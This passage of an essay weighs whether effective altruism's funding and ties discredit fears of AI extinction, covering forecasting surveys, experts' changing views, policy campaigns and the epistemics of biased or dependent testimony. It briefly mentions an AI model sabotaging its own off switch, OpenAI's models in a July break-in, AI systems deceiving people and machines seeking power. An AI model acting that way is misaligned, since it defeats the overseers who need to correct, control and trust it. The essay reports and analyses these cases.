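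People with ties to effective altruism have done much of the surveying of AI researchers about extinction. Universities and governments without those ties could have asked the same questions, with better samples, but mostly haven't.

### What good forecasters think

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the best-known forecasting tournament on extinction, in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting geopolitical events. Over several months, they forecast alone and then in teams, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments.

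The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Estimates varied far more between individuals than between the two groups. Seven people said exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of estimates ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

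About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is the best evidence that the worry is weaker among people with fewer ties to the movement. It doesn't show that the ties caused the difference, since people who study catastrophes may go to such meetups because of their work. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is still a serious risk, because with 8 billion people alive it amounts to about 30 million deaths on average.

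The superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress so far. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The institute later found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their fear of extinction, so this mistake doesn't prove the specialists right about the longer term.

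The format in which people give a probability can affect their answer more than who they are. When the institute asked one group for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it gave people examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. Grace points out that this effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who meant a tiny number in her survey would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right that the effect can't explain most of her result, but such a large gap is a reason to distrust small probabilities from anyone who isn't used to giving them.

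The institute gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it is an insider by the definition used here. But it published forecasts far lower than those the funder's staff tend to cite, which counts against the suspicion that donors can buy the forecasts they want.

In June 2025 the institute started a panel that regularly surveys experts about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The first three rounds focused on AI progress, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects, so they don't replace the tournament's estimates of extinction risk.

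The institute also misworded one of the panel's results. It first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. The institute corrected the report after critics on the EA Forum pointed this out, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

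### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind deep learning. Both began warning publicly about extinction in 2023, and their reputations have probably won the argument more support than any survey has.

Hinton left Google that May. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He had been trying to make computers learn more like brains do, and concluded that digital systems might already have a better method. Thousands of copies of the same model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, while people have to explain things to each other in words. In late 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%.

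Hinton has no known tie of the three kinds that make someone an insider, but he had encountered the movement's ideas. At a meeting in London in 2015, Bostrom asked him about the future of AI, and Hinton said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He knew about the worry for at least eight years before he acted on it, and it was the technology that changed in that time.

Bengio's story is similar, but he has more ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017, and Krueger, one of the first researchers on Britain's AI taskforce, earned his doctorate there. But until the winter of 2022–23, Bengio thought human-level AI was probably decades away. After using ChatGPT, he decided it might take only 5 to 20 years. He has written that it was hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and that he thought of his children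 and grandchild.

Bengio's views changed almost six years after the grant, so the grant probably didn't cause the change. The money he has received since then more likely resulted from his views. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own, with funding from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. He now has ties to the movement, but they don't seem to be the reason he became worried.

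### The experts who disagree

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has heard the same arguments and rejects them. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, because he thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He also argues that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine want to. This is a good reply to the idea that machines will resent people, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, the argument that a machine could have reasons to seek power without any wish to dominate. LeCun expects engineers to build in limits that prevent such power-seeking.

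Until recently, many AI researchers shared his doubts about language models. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then has made that position harder to defend. Vincent Conitzer, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI which designs better AI was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that the latest systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research make it plausible. He also argues that nobody has a clear framework for predicting what would happen next. Even he isn't completely outside the movement, since his laboratory has taken money from Tallinn and Macroscopic Ventures.

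Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object for a different reason. They argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past trips, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and old craters, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them feelings expressed as numbers.

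A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because forecasts of rare events take a very long time to check. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. Even if 1% was correct, there was a 37% chance of that result, so we can't tell from it whether the true chance was 1% or one in a million.

Grace agrees that the numbers are rough, but replies that every policy relies on a guess about the future. A government that does nothing about AI is also guessing, without saying so. Her reply is a reason to take the risk seriously, but not to trust any particular number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk is zero. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to make society more resilient instead of trying to prevent superintelligence.

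### From Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

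An insider organisation wrote the statement and collected the signatures, as in 2023. But effective altruism is unlikely to be the source of Bannon's opinions, since he has campaigned for years against transhumanism, which shaped Bostrom's early work. People could also have signed for several reasons, because the statement lists the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity before extinction.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* in *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders had already spent much of 2025 warning that AI would enrich a few billionaires and destroy workers' jobs. That November he discussed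 AI's dangers with Hinton on stage at Georgetown University.

Sanders's complaint about billionaires is his own, and much closer to Gebru's than to MacAskill's. His argument about losing control has older sources. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress. Good described this process in 1965. Some of the testimony also comes from insiders. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, formerly of MIRI, as saying that he and other researchers "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that the chance of this within ten years is above 10%.

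Officials and scholars in other countries treat the danger as a matter of crisis planning. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a strategy for Europe published in September 2026 by experts including Bengio, the economist Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's former competition commissioner. One of the strategy's five urgent objectives is resilience to AI crises. A week later, an international scientific panel examined the July break-in by OpenAI's models and concluded that stopping it gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems. Neither argument depends on claims about trillions of future lives.

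Some researchers on AI's present harms also support stronger controls, for their own reasons. Laura Weidinger, known for her work on the social risks of language models, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In her comment, she objects to a "mindless race" without assurances that AI will serve the public interest, and she doesn't mention extinction.

Insiders are now divided over the companies they helped create. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* attacked the company critics most often call a product of effective altruism.

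The same month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen is a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. *Claims Journal* reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which effective altruists had not made central to their own campaigns. The suit cites warnings by the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger.

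## If insiders shaped the debate, does that count against the risk?

Public Citizen's lawyers base their argument on who is warning about AI, and David Sacks bases his on who paid for the warnings. Both draw conclusions about AI from facts about the people discussing it. That is sometimes reasonable, but it can't establish the discredit claim (that the worry is unfounded because effective altruists promoted it).

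### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of someone who believes the cat is on the mat because of a blow to the head. The belief is still true if the cat is on the mat. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* discusses the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream is no evidence for or against the ring, which chemists had to test.

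Even an unreliable source doesn't make a claim false. Klement mentions the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. It is right about half the time, so a "yes" from it is no reason to believe the answer is no. A belief's source shows that the belief is probably false only if the source is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. Sacks would have to show that what effective altruists say about AI is usually false, and tracing their funding doesn't show that.

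The origin of a belief can, however, undermine the common argument that AI must pose some danger because so many experts fear it. Klement explains that such arguments assume people hold the belief because it is true, so they fail if something else explains the belief better. If fear of AI were common among researchers mostly because donors had hired the fearful ones, the number of fearful researchers would be poor evidence of danger, but the other evidence would be as strong as before.

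### When all we have is someone's word

Fallacy Files distinguishes testimony from argument. Suppose a stranger says that a bridge is about to collapse. If you have only his word for it, you should care whether he is an engineer and whether he owns the competing ferry. If he shows you a crack in the bridge, his interest in the ferry mostly stops mattering.

Most people have to rely on testimony about AI, because they can't judge for themselves whether a training method will give a system the wrong goals. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

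Open letters with thousands of signatures appeal to the number of experts who agree. Goldman warns against relying too much on that number. In his example, a guru has followers who believe whatever he says. The followers are just as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing their opinions.

The followers' agreement can be worthless as evidence even if they sometimes disagree. Suppose Ben would back 80% of Anna's true claims and 80% of her false ones. His support for a claim is then no evidence that it is true. If he would instead back only 20% of her false claims, his support would multiply the odds that a claim is true by four.

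Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reply with the example of people who repeat a meteorologist's forecasts. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know the meteorologist's record trust him, their trust is evidence that he is good. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, finds this argument persuasive. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be good at telling which colleagues to believe.

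Coady's reply helps AI safety less than it helps climate science. A machine-learning researcher can tell whether Hinton understands neural networks, but it is much harder to tell whether Bostrom is reliable on the risk of human extinction, because there are no past human extinctions to check his judgment against.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes asking whether we could have predicted that two people would agree. If we could have been certain of it beforehand, their shared opinion counts only once. We would expect a graduate of an AI safety fellowship to fear AI. But Hinton had known about the worry for years without acting on it, and few people would have predicted his change of mind in 2023, so his opinion adds more than another graduate's. By the same test, another interview in which LeCun dismisses the risk adds little to his earlier ones.

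People can also depend on the same method without knowing each other. Barnett imagines one person who tells a chicken's sex from how it moves its head, and millions who tell it from how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. If the one person says the chicken is female and the millions say it is male, a bystander should consider the two equally likely. Similarly, a hundred people convinced by the same argument will all be wrong if the argument is wrong, even if none of them has ever met an effective altruist. The views of people with no ties to the movement are better evidence than those of insiders, but they are not fully independent.

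### How much are a hundred opinions worth?

Most experts are neither clones nor strangers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n people make equally accurate estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If each estimate has variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

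m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose 100 people estimate the risk from AI, and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0.1, their estimates carry as much weight as about 9 independent ones (100/10.9). If r is 0.5, they carry as much weight as about 2 (100/50.5). Adding more people from the same circle barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

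These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured r for opinions about AI risk. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgments in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But experts also agree when they are all correct, so their errors may be much less correlated than their judgments.

A few outsiders can count for more than a large crowd of insiders. If 100 insiders count as two independent people, adding ten people whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's raises the total to twelve. The formula also applies to sceptics who work for the same company or learned their doubts from the same professor.

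### An alarm that nearly always rings

An expert's interests can make a warning less informative, even if nobody else has influenced the expert. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that AI poses a serious threat to humanity. Someone whose career depends on the threat would have a 90% chance of warning about it if it is real and an 80% chance if it isn't.

Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. The threat is real in 50 of them, and this person sounds the alarm in 45 of those. He also sounds it in 760 of the 950 worlds where the threat isn't real. The threat is therefore real in 45 of the 805 worlds where he sounds the alarm, or 5.6%, so his alarm raises your estimate only slightly from the original 5%.

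Now suppose, again for illustration, that the alarm comes from someone who has a 0.6 probability of sounding it if the threat is real and 0.2 if it isn't. She sounds it in 30 of the dangerous worlds and 190 of the safe ones, so your estimate should rise to 30/220, or 13.6%. She misses more real threats than he does, but her alarm is much better evidence because she raises fewer false alarms.

Neither alarm lowers the estimate below 5%. An alarm could do that only if the person were more likely to sound it when there was no threat than when there was one. If insiders would have warned us whether or not AI was dangerous, that is a reason to ignore their warnings and go back to 5%, not to conclude that AI is safe.

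Their silence would be more informative. If either person stayed silent, your estimate should fall to about 2.6%. So it's worth noticing when people with a reason to sound the alarm publish reassuring numbers, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

### Everyone has something to gain

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of studies funded by nonprofits, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have tested more promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a doctor should be less impressed by a favourable study if the manufacturer paid for it, and more impressed by an unfavourable one.

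AI companies that profit from light regulation have a similar reason to reassure people. Suppose such a company would call AI safe with a probability of 0.9 if it is safe and 0.8 if it isn't. Its reassurance should then lower your estimate of the threat from 5% to only about 4.5%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from investors who fund campaigns against regulation and from officials who fear that a slowdown would sink the stock market.

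Company heads who warn about AI seem to be speaking against their own interests, which would make their warnings more credible. But they may also gain if investors think their products are immensely powerful, or if strict rules keep out smaller competitors, so it is hard to know how much to discount what they say. Warnings are more informative when the speaker gives something up, as Hinton did when he left his job at Google, although at 75 he could presumably afford to.

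Insiders have grants, jobs and reputations to protect. Goldman describes how a whole field may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding, especially when talking to outsiders. A layperson will struggle to notice this, because the other experts she consults may have the same bias. AI safety is vulnerable to this bias because most of its outside money comes from one funder.

Scholars who study AI's present harms compete for attention too. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, complained on Pierson and Gibert's podcast (in the episode *David Thorstad*) that universities struggle to compete with a "massive influx of philanthropic money and media attention." He may well be right, but academics who are losing that competition also have a reason to hope that the fear of extinction is mistaken.

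In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that this is often our situation. Ignoring all of them would mean losing whatever they know. One alternative is to check their track records. Goldman points out that hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. People who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still learn to trust her if she keeps getting such predictions right.

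The same check works for some predictions about AI. For example, the 2022 tournament's forecasts for the mathematics olympiad turned out too low. But forecasts of extinction can't be tested by waiting for the outcome.

### What anyone can check

These discounts apply when we take someone's word for something. If you can follow an argument yourself, it no longer matters whether its author would have reached the same conclusion anyway. A biased mathematician can say that a false theorem is true, but she can't write a valid proof of it. The same goes for experiments that others can repeat. If a safety group reports that a model sabotages its own off switch, and a company that hoped to prove the group wrong gets the same result, the group's funding hardly matters.

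Few readers will repeat an experiment themselves, but they benefit if people with opposing interests can repeat it and would gain from finding a mistake. Readers who can't follow a technical dispute can still watch how the experts argue. Goldman suggests that if one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other never responds, the first probably knows more, though a practised debater can give the same impression.

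In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) agrees that technical arguments should take priority over speculation about people's motives. He adds that someone who stops trusting a source should re-examine everything she learned from it, and be very suspicious if it all still seems right. A former effective altruist who follows this advice would reconsider the case for AI risk from the beginning instead of simply switching sides.

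Experiments that anyone can check may still give a misleading picture as a group. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined drug researchers who work honestly to rule out one side effect and never think to look for another. Similarly, if donors pay mostly for tests meant to catch AI systems deceiving people, we may learn a lot about when deception happens but little about how rare it is. Paying researchers who expect the opposite result would help.

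### Thorstad's answer to the longtermists

Thorstad shows how to criticise longtermists by answering their arguments. He is an insider himself, because he spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has ties to effective altruism (EA), and his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. Anyone who rejects claims because they come from EA insiders would have to reject his criticism too. Pierson and Gibert also disclose a link to EA, a grant that helped them start their podcast.

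He admires the movement's early insistence on evidence but thinks longtermists have relaxed it. Researchers can run trials to see whether malaria nets save lives, but they can't run trials to test the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that if humanity survives its present dangers, the risk of extinction will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low.

Longtermists' calculations depend heavily on this hypothesis. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, forever. On average, it would survive nine more centuries. Removing all the risk from this century, but none from later ones, would raise that average to ten. The extra century would add about 13 billion people at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year.

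Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point, from 10% to 9.9%, would gain 130 million people. In the example with 8 trillion future people at stake, the same cut saved 8 billion, about 60 times as many, but that example left out the risks humanity would still face later. Thorstad argues that ignoring this background risk is one of the ways longtermists exaggerate the value of preventing extinction.

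Longtermists can reply that a superintelligent AI with the right goals might protect humanity from later dangers, which would make the time of perils real. They can also point out that 130 million is still a lot of people. Saving that many with malaria nets would cost over $700 billion at GiveWell's figure of about $5,500 per life, assuming that many people were at risk from malaria. Cutting the risk from AI would still be a bargain if someone could do it for a few billion dollars. Thorstad doubts that, because he thinks the risk isn't very high and the projects donors fund to reduce it aren't very effective.

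The calculation is about how much is lost if humanity dies out, not how likely AI is to cause it, so it isn't a reply to people who fear for those alive today. Thorstad's argument against runaway improvement in AI is relevant to that likelihood. Researchers can test it by measuring whether progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors.
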